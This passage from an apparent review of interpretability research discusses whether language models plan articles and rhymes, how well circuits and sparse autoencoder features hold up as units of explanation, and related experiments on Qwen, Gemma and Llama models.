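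Raw feature counts are unreliable for comparing models of different size. Each model has its own transcoders, with 163,840 features per layer regardless of the model's size, and a deeper model has more layers in which to find qualifying features. Comparing successes with failures within the 4- or 8-billion-parameter model avoids these problems.

### Boosting the planned word

Hanna and Ameisen then multiplied the activations of each model's planning features by five on the prompts it had got wrong. On prompts that needed "an", this greatly raised the probability of the right article, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Setting the features to zero on prompts that a model had got right had the opposite effect. Neither change made much difference where the answer was "a", presumably because the models default to "a". Boosting randomly chosen active features didn't help.

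Boosting a few features with an obvious meaning fixed the model's failure, which seems to support the single-feature view. But the result could be misleading if the direction in which the "accountant" feature writes happens to resemble the model's output direction for "an", because boosting the feature would then directly make "an" more likely.

To check, the researchers repeated the boost while holding all other features at their original values. The effect was much weaker, and the boost now lowered the probability of the right article about as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect therefore passed through other features, including those for saying "a" or "an". The researchers also boosted the same planning features in the middle of simple children's stories. The models often went on to write the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, so the features no longer controlled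 the preceding word when the sentence did not call for an article.

The boost also comes from different features in different prompts. An "accountant" feature doesn't help when the upcoming noun is "owl". Any feature shared by all the prompts would have to be something like "say an", which can't determine when "an" is correct. The ability to choose articles consists of links from many noun features to a few article features, along with something that detects when an article is due.

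Another objection is that the model may store "an accountant" as one long word and so never have to plan. Hanna and Ameisen point to the task about dogs, since the model is unlikely to store "is 1 dog left" whole. Boosting the planning features also worked in that task, on the prompts that needed "is".

Their results in Spanish and Chinese are more mixed. No model exceeded 0.6 recall on Spanish nouns that take "la", the less common article in the dataset. The few planning features that were active often corresponded to the English word, which has no gender. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English has "four head of cattle". On ten sentences, the researchers replaced one noun's planning features with another's and counted how often the measure word changed to match. The rate rose from about 20 per cent in the smallest model to 52 per cent in the largest,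 and it was roughly half as high when other features could not respond to the change. The graphs often contained no feature for the particular measure word, so the transcoders probably missed part of the computation.

### Rhymes in the Qwen models

Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines for couplets on 43 topics and had each model write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent counting matching vowels as rhymes.

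The circuit in the larger models is closer to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude. The model begins the second line with little sign of a target word. A few tokens before the end, features for "near the end of a line" activate and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. Those heads copy over features for its sound, such as "rhymes with -ayed", which then promote a rhyming word.

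Several experiments support this account. Boosting the "near the end" features early in the second line made most models rhyme more than two words too soon, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". On couplets chosen because the models had rhymed them, suppressing these features cut the larger models' rhyming rate from 100 per cent to below 20. Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line had the same effect, apparently because the heads could no longer locate the end of that line.

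The sound features meet the condition for forward planning, at least in the larger models. When the researchers suppressed these features at the end of the first line and added the sound features from another couplet, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time.

If a model plans backward from a rhyme, steering it towards a new rhyme should also change the earlier words in the line to suit that rhyme. Steering did change the earlier words. To test whether the changed words suited the new rhyme better than the originals, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each line and had the model fill it in while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the words it had written under steering. The result is largely negative, although the larger models showed a slight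 trend in the expected direction.

The models show hints of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes built a phrase around the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Only about 10 per cent of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it, and smaller models did worse.

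### Planning in models with one billion parameters

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used steering vectors instead of transcoders. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's activity at the end of 85 first lines, then subtracted one sound's average from another's to get a steering vector. Adding the vector for "-ight" at the last word of a line ending in "wing" makes a model rhyme with "light" instead. This worked in all 23 models, though less well in those that were worst at rhyming.

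Their test for backward planning also removes the last word of the second line, but it removes the first line and the steering as well. Every model still chose a word with the right sound more often than chance, as expected if the remaining words lead towards a rhyme. Lines that a model had written under steering led towards the new sound about as often as ordinary lines led towards the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that models with one billion or more parameters plan implicitly.

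I think the two tests differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. In the Qwen test, the model could get the rhyme from the steered features, so the words in between could add little. In the other test, the model could get the rhyme only from those words, so even a slight bias towards it should show up. Some of that bias may come from subject matter. Steering at "wing" with an average of lines ending in "light", "night" and similar words could make the next line more likely to be about light, and such a line tends to end in "light" without any planning. The researchers balanced their training lines so that no single word dominated, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

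The studies also differ on the articles "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues steered models at the end of a question towards a different answer, such as "whale" instead of "elephant", and the choice of article shifted accordingly in all 23 models. Their prompts contained two worked examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", and they kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer. Hanna and Ameisen gave a single example, drawn at random from a dataset in which "a" is more than three times as common as "an". The size at which models appear to plan an article probably depends a good deal on how the experiment is set up.

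A small experiment on Gemma3 27B tested whether steering changes the model's planned number or only the verb before it. The question says that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and the answer begins "Now there". Steering the model towards the answer 1 made it write "is" in 93 per cent of its answers and "1" in 58 per cent. The verb alone does not explain the wrong number, because the model never continued with "1" when the researchers wrote "is" into the answer without steering. On this prompt, then, steering had changed a representation of the number, which in turn affected the verb. Such clear results were rare, and across the whole dataset steering changed the number in at most 9 per cent of cases.

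### Where the rhyme is kept

Steering at the last word of the first line doesn't show whether a model plans its rhyme in advance. The second line has to rhyme with that word, so changing it would redirect even a model that looks back for a rhyme only when it needs one. The newline is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own, so any information about rhyme there must come from earlier computation.

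Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, they also identified a single sparse autoencoder feature that is active on words rhyming with "night" and on the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, where no rhyme is due. When they replaced a feature for "-eep" with this one at the newline after a line ending in "weep", 832 of 1,000 continuations ended with an "-ight" rhyme. Llama-3.1-8B has a similar feature, but it isn't active on the newline, and steering at the newline doesn't work.

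Even in the Gemma models, the plan seems to specify a sound more than a word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models towards "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, they could change the word's probability by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B. They suggest planning for a specific word may need a larger model, such as Claude.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeats the Claude experiment more closely, using cross-layer transcoders for open models. In all seven settings, steering changed the rhyme only when applied at the final token of the prompt, never at the newline. Features for the upcoming rhyme were not especially common at the newline either.

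Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated what a model represents at the newline from what it uses there. They studied 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. First they trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activity at different tokens. Probes at the newline were more accurate than probes at the first word of the second line, and the gap grew with model size. In Gemma-3 the gap rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the other two families it was clearly above zero only in the largest models.

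Ma and Rui then patched each model by running it on a line ending in "fright" and replacing its activity at one token with activity from a run on the same line ending in "fear". If the model used the rhyme information at that token, the second line should end with something like "appear" instead of "night". The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when Ma and Rui patched all layers at once.

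| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

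Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the newline. When Ma and Rui patched this model one layer at a time, the last word mattered in the early layers, then lost most of its influence around layer 30, just as the newline gained influence, a shift they call a handoff. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could find the rhyme at the newline, but changing the activity there had almost no effect. Attention heads may copy the last word's sound to the newline without any later component using it.

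Within the Gemma-3 family, the figure jumps from 0 per cent at 12 billion parameters to 67 per cent at 27 billion. The larger model had acquired a different way of carrying the information rather than a new capability. The 12-billion model could already rhyme very well by looking back at the last word, since it took up the new rhyme in 90 per cent of cases when Ma and Rui patched that word. Maar and colleagues consider it an open question whether the larger model's method makes it better at planning.

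### Three heads or five

Ma and Rui traced the handoff in Gemma-3-27B to a few attention heads. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the newline to the last word. The top three attend to almost nothing else. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads at the newline with those from the run on the other prompt.

Replacing one, two or three attention heads had almost no effect. Replacing five made 46 per cent of the lines switch to the new rhyme, and replacing more, up to ten, didn't raise the rate. Replacing the entire residual stream at the newline, at the best single layer, made 63 per cent switch. Replacing random sets of heads, or the MLP outputs at the newline, had no effect.

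They also ran a stricter version that follows the rhyme along a single path. They changed only the last word's activity, recorded each head's resulting output at the newline, and inserted just those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. With five heads, 57 per cent of lines switched, but only 32 per cent did with fifteen.

The five heads may work only as a group, or they may be redundant, and changing some of them could have much the same result in either case. If each head supplies part of the rhyme, changing only some of them might produce nothing usable. This is possible because Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 represents the vowel and the final consonant of a rhyme with separate features. If every head instead carries the whole rhyme, three heads may indicate "fear" while the others, together with any information that later tokens get directly from the last word, still indicate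 "fright" and outweigh them.

The model may not contain a threshold. If each replaced head adds 1.9 to the log-odds of the new rhyme, which start at −9.6, the log-odds are −3.9 with three heads, −2.0 with four and −0.1 with five. These correspond to switching rates of 2, 12 and 48 per cent. All five heads contribute equally in this example, but the rate seems to jump because a steady rise in log-odds hardly changes a probability that is still close to zero.

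The lines that don't switch to the new rhyme could help distinguish joint dependence from redundancy. If the three heads are redundant, most lines should still rhyme with "fright" after the heads are replaced. If the heads depend on one another, many lines should rhyme with neither word. The rate of switching, which Ma and Rui measured, is the same in both cases.

The sample is also small. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts and drew 20 lines for each. In the full residual-stream test, the rate varied from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs, with an average of 63 per cent and a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 78. The difference between three heads and five is probably real, but the drop from five to fifteen in the stricter test may be due to chance.

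There is better evidence that the two positions are redundant. Maar and colleagues prevented Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the newline, or to both. It did badly only when it could attend to neither. With either one available, it still rhymed and planned well, although the words leading up to the rhyme were best when it had both. So this model doesn't need the newline to rhyme, even though patching the newline can redirect the rhyme most of the time. The model can still use the last word when the newline is blocked, but patching puts wrong information at the newline, which can change the rhyme even when the last word is available.

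In Gemma2 9B, the next stage of the circuit involves few components. Maar and colleagues steered the model at the newline, recorded the outputs of two attention heads at a later token, and inserted only those outputs into a run without steering. In four couplets, this reproduced between 59 and 93 per cent of the change that steering caused in the model's preference between two continuations. Partial effects are visible because they measured a difference in logits rather than a rate of switching. The MLP blocks in layers 30 to 39 then convert the heads' outputs into specific words.

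### A weak feature or a missing connection

The studies of articles and rhymes describe two ways a model can have the relevant information and still not use it. The feature carrying the information may be too weakly active, or it may have no connection to the feature that would use it. Suppose "say an" has a threshold of 2, and in an attribution graph "accountant" has an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 1 to "say an", so the edge between them is 0.5. Boosting the activation fivefold raises the edge to 2.5, which is enough to pass the threshold. If the weight is zero, the edge stays at zero however much the activation is boosted.

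The mid-sized Qwen models seem to have features for the planned noun that can already influence the article, but on many prompts too few of these features are active. Boosting the features fivefold could also compensate for a weak connection. For example, if a feature's activation is 2 and the connection's weight is 0.3, the boost raises the edge from 0.6 to 3.0. Based on the counts of active features, weak activation is the more likely problem in these models, but Hanna and Ameisen didn't test the connections separately.

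Ma and Rui also steered Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B at the newline, using large averages of activity from lines with another rhyme. Even this stronger signal had no effect, so the models probably lack components that would use rhyme information there.

The single-feature view accounts better for the first case, and the circuit view for the second. In the first, the single-feature view is right about what the model is short of, and a researcher who monitored the "accountant" features could sometimes foresee the error. But boosting those features alone has a weak effect, which shows that they complete the ability only because the route from noun to article is already in place. In the second case, looking for features would be misleading, because a researcher who found rhyme information at the newline in Llama-3.1-70B might well wrongly conclude that the model plans its rhymes there.

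Size alone doesn't determine which case a model falls into. Gemma2 9B uses the newline, but the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. The Qwen models chose almost perfectly between "is" and "are" at 8 billion parameters, but needed 14 billion to do so between "a" and "an". Training also matters. Qwen-3 models not trained to follow instructions were slightly better than the instruction-trained versions at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing "is", even though they could do the subtraction.

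Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan one task at a time, starting with those where planning most improves prediction. They also suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning backwards. During training, each prediction is based on the correct preceding text, so if the model would have chosen "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies "an" and the mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. Training a model to continue from its own mistakes might encourage more planning.

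If planning develops in this piecemeal way, there may be no general planning feature or single planning circuit to find. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question. That task depends more on a different head and on the last MLP blocks. In both tasks, though, the model represents what it will output later and adjusts the words before it.

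## How well features and circuits hold up as units of explanation

Most circuit studies trace a single task, so they can't show whether the parts they find are specific to that task. Feature studies take their features from one dictionary, and another dictionary might divide the same activity differently. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 test one of these limitations.

Li and Subramani ran the broadest check on circuits, applying their tests of consistency and specificity to six tasks. The models had to add two-digit numbers, evaluate true-or-false expressions, name the recipient when one of two people gives something away, pick the colour of an object described in a passage, and answer two sets of school science questions, one easier and one harder. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They extracted circuits from 1,000 examples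 of each task and measured accuracy on another 200.

### Scoring every part of a model

Each prompt has a corrupted version with a different right answer, such as another sum or the same multiple-choice options in a new order. Patching every part of a model separately would take too long, so Li and Subramani estimated the effect of each patch from gradients. One method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), gives a part $c$ the score

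$$\hat e_c=\big(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac1m\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L\big(z'+\tfrac km(z-z')\big)}{\partial a_c}.$$

The first factor is the difference in the part's activity between the original prompt $x$ and the corrupted prompt $x'$. The second is the sensitivity of the log-probability $L$ of the right answer to that activity, averaged over $m=5$ points on the line between the two prompts' starting vectors, $z$ and $z'$. The other method, relevance patching (RelP), also multiplies a difference by a sensitivity, but it computes the sensitivity only at the corrupted prompt and holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed.

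The researchers ran the analysis twice, first with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts (234 to 1,188 per model) and then with single MLP neurons (roughly 229,000 to 350,000). The top-scoring 10 per cent of parts form the circuit for one prompt, and the task's circuit contains every part that appears in at least half of the prompt circuits. Reuse measures consistency as the share of an average prompt circuit that the task's circuit covers. The other two measures involve removing parts by setting their activity to zero. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when the task's circuit is removed than when a matched random set is removed, as a fraction of normal accuracy. The specificity gap is how much more it loses than when other tasks' circuits are removed.

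| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. With circuits found by EAP-IG, removing the circuit for science questions harms addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition does. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific, but few of the same neurons recur from one prompt to the next. Replacing activity with averages instead of zeros gave much the same results.

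### Why the large parts are not specific

Some of the overlap between circuits for different tasks follows from counting. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit for one prompt contains about 24 of these parts. With EAP-IG, around 22 of them are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 share at least 18, so even circuits for unrelated tasks would have most of their parts in common. In the two Llama models, the EAP-IG circuits for sums included practically all 28 MLP blocks, and removing every MLP block would presumably ruin performance on any task.

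The circuits for different tasks may also really share parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads sends about three quarters of its attention to the marker at the start of the text and seems to do little else. Another attends to the digits in a sum, the truth values in a logical expression and the names in a sentence about two people. It may fetch the items that the question is about in every task, which would make it necessary to all of them without being specific to any.

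Earlier researchers often took overlap between two tasks' circuits as evidence that the tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study of GPT-2 Medium by Merullo and colleagues, in which 78 per cent of the attention heads in the circuit for naming a recipient also belonged to the circuit for a task about coloured objects. But circuits overlap even between addition and science questions, so researchers need to compare such a figure with the overlap between unrelated tasks before it can support that conclusion.

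Addition is a partial exception to the lack of specificity. For each pair of tasks, the researchers took the parts that appeared for every prompt and separated those in both circuits from those in only one. Removing the parts exclusive to addition reduced accuracy on addition by 95 per cent, but on the other tasks by only 25 per cent on average. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive parts harmed unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. When the researchers kept only the top 1 per cent of parts, addition's circuit was specific in most of the models. So some capabilities may well be separable at this level, but a large circuit obscures the separation because it includes so many general-purpose parts.

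### Two methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP estimate roughly the same thing, so their circuits for the same task should be similar. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number of distinct parts across both. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with nothing in common score 0. The two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task scored 0.23 on average. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

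EAP-IG tends to choose MLP blocks, which inflates the second figure, while RelP generally chooses more heads and later layers. The low necessity of RelP's circuits, 0.11, also suggests that many of the heads and blocks it chose are not very important. The two methods' neuron circuits had an overlap score of 0.16, so about 28 per cent of each circuit appears in the other if they are the same size. This disagreement is harder to attribute to one of the methods, because the neuron circuits' average necessity was almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.50.

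Two largely different sets of neurons can therefore both be important to the same task. If many more neurons contribute than fit into a circuit of this size, each method may have found only some of them. This makes it misleading to call a circuit "the" circuit for a task when only one method has produced it. The broader conclusions are more robust than the lists of neurons, because the same trade-off between consistency and specificity appeared with both methods.

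### What recurs when the names change

Li and Subramani tested whether sparse autoencoder features combine the consistency of large parts with the specificity of neurons. They used Gemma-2-2B and public dictionaries of about 16,000 features for each of its 26 layers. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features, compared with 9.4 for neurons in the same model. Most of the improvement came from addition, where reuse was 41 per cent for features and 4 for neurons. The average specificity gap, measured as a share of normal accuracy, was 28.3 per cent for features and 29.7 for neurons.

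Results on the recipient task may explain why reuse is so low. Removing the 256 features that appeared for at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing the top tenth of each prompt's own features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

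If a capability is an arrangement of interchangeable parts, prompts that use the same capability should share only some of their features. A simplified version of the Dallas circuit has five groups of features, "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the Oakland version, the city, the state and the answer are different. Across prompts about fifty states, only two of the five groups, "capital" and "say a capital", recur, so reuse is 40 per cent even though the arrangement is the same each time. Reuse would be 100 per cent if one counted roles, such as "the state" and "say the name of its capital", instead of individual features.

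Low reuse is therefore weak evidence against the circuit view, but this defence depends on researchers' judgement about which features have the same role, and with enough freedom they can find matching roles in almost any two graphs. An intervention such as replacing "Texas" with "California" can test whether features share a role. Li and Subramani suggest that it may be better to define a circuit as a "fuzzy" subgraph that varies across inputs.

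High reuse does not guarantee a capability either. They also measured reuse at ten points in the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, this time counting only heads and MLP blocks that appeared in at least 95 per cent of prompt circuits. Reuse was highest, at 44 to 67 per cent, during the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens, when accuracy on addition, the science questions and the colour questions was still near chance. It then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. Early in training, a model may use the same parts for every prompt because it has not yet learned to process prompts differently.

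The models in the main experiments are small, and none of the six tasks requires a long answer. Larger models might have enough capacity for circuits that are both stable and distinct.

### How one feature becomes twenty

A dictionary with more entries tends to divide one feature into several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. Suppose a model represents each of twenty US states by a vector

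$$h_i=g+s_i ,$$

where $g$ is the same for all of them and $s_i$ is different for each state. Let all these directions be perpendicular and of length 1, and let the states occur equally often. The table compares three dictionaries on the word "Texas", leaving out the slight shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes.

| Size of dictionary | Active features | Squared length left unexplained | Total strength |
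|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "US state" | 47.5% | 1.02 |
| 20 | "Texas" | 0 | 1.41 |
| 21 | "US state" and "Texas" | 0 | 2.00 |

The same language model can yield different features depending on the autoencoder's dictionary. With only one entry, the best direction is very close to the general direction $g$, and a researcher would report one feature for US states. With twenty entries, the autoencoder can use a direction $(g+s_i)/\sqrt2$ for each state, where $s_i$ is specific to that state, and the researcher would report twenty features. A third dictionary keeps a general feature and adds a specific one for each state. It might seem the most sensible, but two features have to be active at once, so their total strength is higher. The training penalty is proportional to that total, so training favours the second dictionary.

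A related problem is absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a failure in which other features partly capture a concept that its main feature should represent. In the toy example, suppose the dictionary has a "US state" feature along $g$ and room for only one state-specific feature. If Texas is the most common state, training will probably give that feature the direction $(g+s_{\text{Texas}})/\sqrt2$. This direction already includes $g$, so the "US state" feature no longer needs to be active on "Texas". The passages that activate the "US state" feature most strongly would mention many states and wouldn't reveal the exception. If someone removed this feature and the model still answered questions about Texas, they might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the general concept.

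Splitting and absorption weaken any argument that depends on counting features. A dictionary of a different size might have produced a different number of persona features in GPT-4o. Evidence that a capability involves many features is also weaker, since some of them may be fragments of a single feature.

The effect of a group of features is less arbitrary. In the dictionary of twenty, "Texas" has strength $\sqrt2$ and its direction has an overlap of $1/\sqrt2$ with $g$, so it contributes exactly 1 to any later component that responds to $g$, the same as the general feature does in the dictionary of 21. The average of all twenty directions also has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with $g$. This is a good argument for the supernodes in attribution graphs, because grouping features can recover a general feature that the dictionary split. Intervening on the group can then test whether the grouping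 was right.

Splitting may matter less for circuits than the toy example suggests. When Li and Subramani repeated three of their tasks with dictionaries four times as large, reuse stayed the same on two and fell slightly on the third, addition. Splitting therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason their feature circuits vary so much between prompts.

### Whether retraining recovers the same features

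Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired every feature with one in the reference to maximize total cosine similarity, first for the encoders and then for the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities exceeded 0.7.

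For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2.2 per cent of features met this standard after training on 5 million activations, rising to 28.9 per cent after 50 million. For a basic ReLU autoencoder, the share rose from 28.4 to 47.3 per cent. Even with the smaller amounts of data, the autoencoders reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction does not show that two dictionaries contain the same features.

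A looser standard gives a more favourable result. In the first type, pairing features by encoder and pairing them by decoder gave the same partner for 66.6 per cent of features, even with the smallest amount of data. But partners can differ greatly in meaning. One feature for the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions was paired with a feature for mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. Other partners match closely. For example, both dictionaries had a feature for comparative adjectives and adverbs, often followed by "than".

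These figures may even be too favourable. In two of the three example pairs that the paper lists, both features have the same index number in their dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless the autoencoders had started from the same random weights. If they did, the experiment measures the effect of the amount of data but not of the starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that the starting weights substantially change which features an autoencoder learns.

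More data can't always solve this. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data approaches the one trained on all of it, but only under certain conditions. One is that only one dictionary is best under the training objective, ignoring the order of its entries. If two dictionaries do equally well, as the second and third in the toy example would without a sparsity penalty, the data give no reason to prefer either.

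Defenders of features can point to two other papers that Ghosh and colleagues cite. Lan and colleagues found that dictionaries with different features still span similar spaces, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features which change with the random start carry little information for reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur. On this reading, a subspace is a better unit than a single feature, and defenders of the single-feature view should claim that a capability depends on a few dimensions of activity, however many dictionary entries describe them.

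That version of the view is easier to defend but less convenient, because a subspace has no natural label and can contain several distinctions at once. The subspace for US states in the toy example has many dimensions, and a researcher would still have to find the ones that a later component uses.

### Modules of features that are active together

If single features are fragments, one remedy is to join those that are active together. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, did this for Gemma 2 2B. At each layer, they kept every feature that was among the five most active at any token of a prompt. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the tokens correlated above 0.9. After discarding features active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text, they treated each connected group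 as a module.

For a question about China's capital, the method produced one module for China and one for capitals. Prompts about China's capital and its currency produced identical China modules. Deng and colleagues then tested the modules on questions with different wording. When they suppressed the China module and amplified the one for Nigeria, the model output "English" for a question about China's language. When they replaced the module for languages with the one for capitals, the model output "Beijing".

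The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced the intended answer. A concept is a country, word or verb, and a relation is what the question asks about it.

| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Translating words | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Transforming verbs | 48 | 23 | 19 |

Country facts fit the idea of interchangeable parts very well. The same few modules can be recombined, and neither "Nigeria" nor "language" alone determines the answer "English". But the experiment leaves the rest of the model intact, so it doesn't locate the step that produces the answer from the two modules. The method largely failed for verbs. Replacing the relation never produced a synonym, an antonym or a past tense, perhaps because these relations don't have a module separate from the verb.

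The modules show another way that dictionaries multiply features. Each layer has its own dictionary, so a single direction for China that persisted in the residual stream would appear as a chain of features, one per layer, with nearly identical activity. The method searches for such chains, so some modules may be one feature repeated across the layers' dictionaries. Deng and colleagues report that modules have a more complete effect than individual features, as one would expect if changing one feature in a chain left the others in place.

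Feature descriptions were often little help in finding the modules. None of the descriptions in the modules for Spain mentioned Spain, and some modules for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. The researchers had to identify most modules by changing them and observing the effects.

### Circuits without a dictionary

These difficulties would matter less if researchers didn't need dictionaries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as small as those made of features. The main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has", so it must track whether the subject, rather than a nearer noun, is plural.

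The researchers scored a circuit in two ways. First, they replaced the activity of all the other neurons with averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained, which should ideally be 100 per cent. Then they replaced only the circuit's activity, which should ideally leave none of that preference. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both ideals. The first test is the strict kind of sufficiency test for neurons, but the attention heads apparently kept working normally throughout.

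Earlier studies made neurons look worse than they are by measuring individual coordinates of the MLP block's output. The block computes each neuron's activity first and then mixes all the neurons into that output. Measuring the output coordinates gave circuits about 100 times larger than measuring the neurons before the mixing. This difference is expected because the block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so training favors lining up useful distinctions with individual neurons, which is not true of the output coordinates. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP as the attribution method closed the rest of the gap between neurons and features.

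A small circuit of neurons can still be hard to interpret, because each neuron may respond to several unrelated things. But finding one doesn't require training a dictionary, and the circuit has none of the error terms that dictionaries leave. Since small circuits exist even among neurons, the autoencoder's sparsity penalty is unlikely to be the only reason feature circuits are sparse.

Li and Subramani seem to contradict this result, since their average task circuit in Gemma-2-2B contained 226 features but 2,242 neurons. Much of that difference is due to their selection rule. They took the top 10 per cent of all 239,616 neurons, but the top 10 per cent of only those features whose activity differed between the original and corrupted prompts, which numbered at most about 31,000. Still, the feature circuits were about as necessary and specific as the neuron circuits, with a tenth as many parts.

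The studies' findings on whether the same neurons recur across examples are also more compatible than they seem. Subject-verb agreement sentences follow rigid templates and involve only one distinction, singular or plural, so the same neurons can handle nearly all of them. Science questions draw on different facts each time, so we would expect little overlap between their neuron circuits.

### What later layers do with a feature

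In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) interpreted features from the weights rather than from the passages that activate them. They treat a feature as a pair of directions, one that the encoder reads and one that the decoder writes. Comparing the encoder direction with the model's vectors for input words shows which words should activate the feature, and comparing the decoder direction with the output vectors shows which words the feature promotes. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, one feature promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

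Only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma-2 models promoted a coherent group of words. This figure depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, so it is more useful for comparing layers than for estimating how many features have a meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, features tied to input words were common in the early layers but soon became rare, while features tied to output words were nearly absent in the earliest layers and made up over half of the features in the final layer.

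To see what else features might do, Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's write direction by the query and key weights of the attention heads in the next layer. This shows whether the feature should change what a token attends to or how much attention the token receives. They found features that strongly affect one or the other, usually in only a few heads. In the Gemma models, whose layers alternate between attending to nearby text and to the full text, the number of such features rose and fell in the same two-layer pattern.

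They tested these predictions by removing each feature and, for comparison, another feature of similar size that was active at the same position. At the median of each set of tests, removing a feature predicted to direct a token's attention changed that attention at least 43 times as much as removing the comparison feature. For features predicted to attract attention, the corresponding ratio was between 9 and 37.

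Two features can be active on similar text but have different effects because later layers respond to them differently. A label based on the passages that activate a feature leaves out this difference. The weights do contain this information, but they describe connections, so a feature is defined partly by its relation to other parts of the model. The method covers only direct effects on the output and the next attention layer, which leaves most of a long circuit unexamined.

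### Meaning as a network of relations

In philosophy, holism is the idea that something is what it is because of its relations to other things. Grindrod defends holism about how language models represent the meanings of words. Word2vec, an early language model with a single hidden layer, placed words with similar meanings near one another in a space. None of the dimensions had an obvious meaning, so a word's position was informative only in relation to other words.

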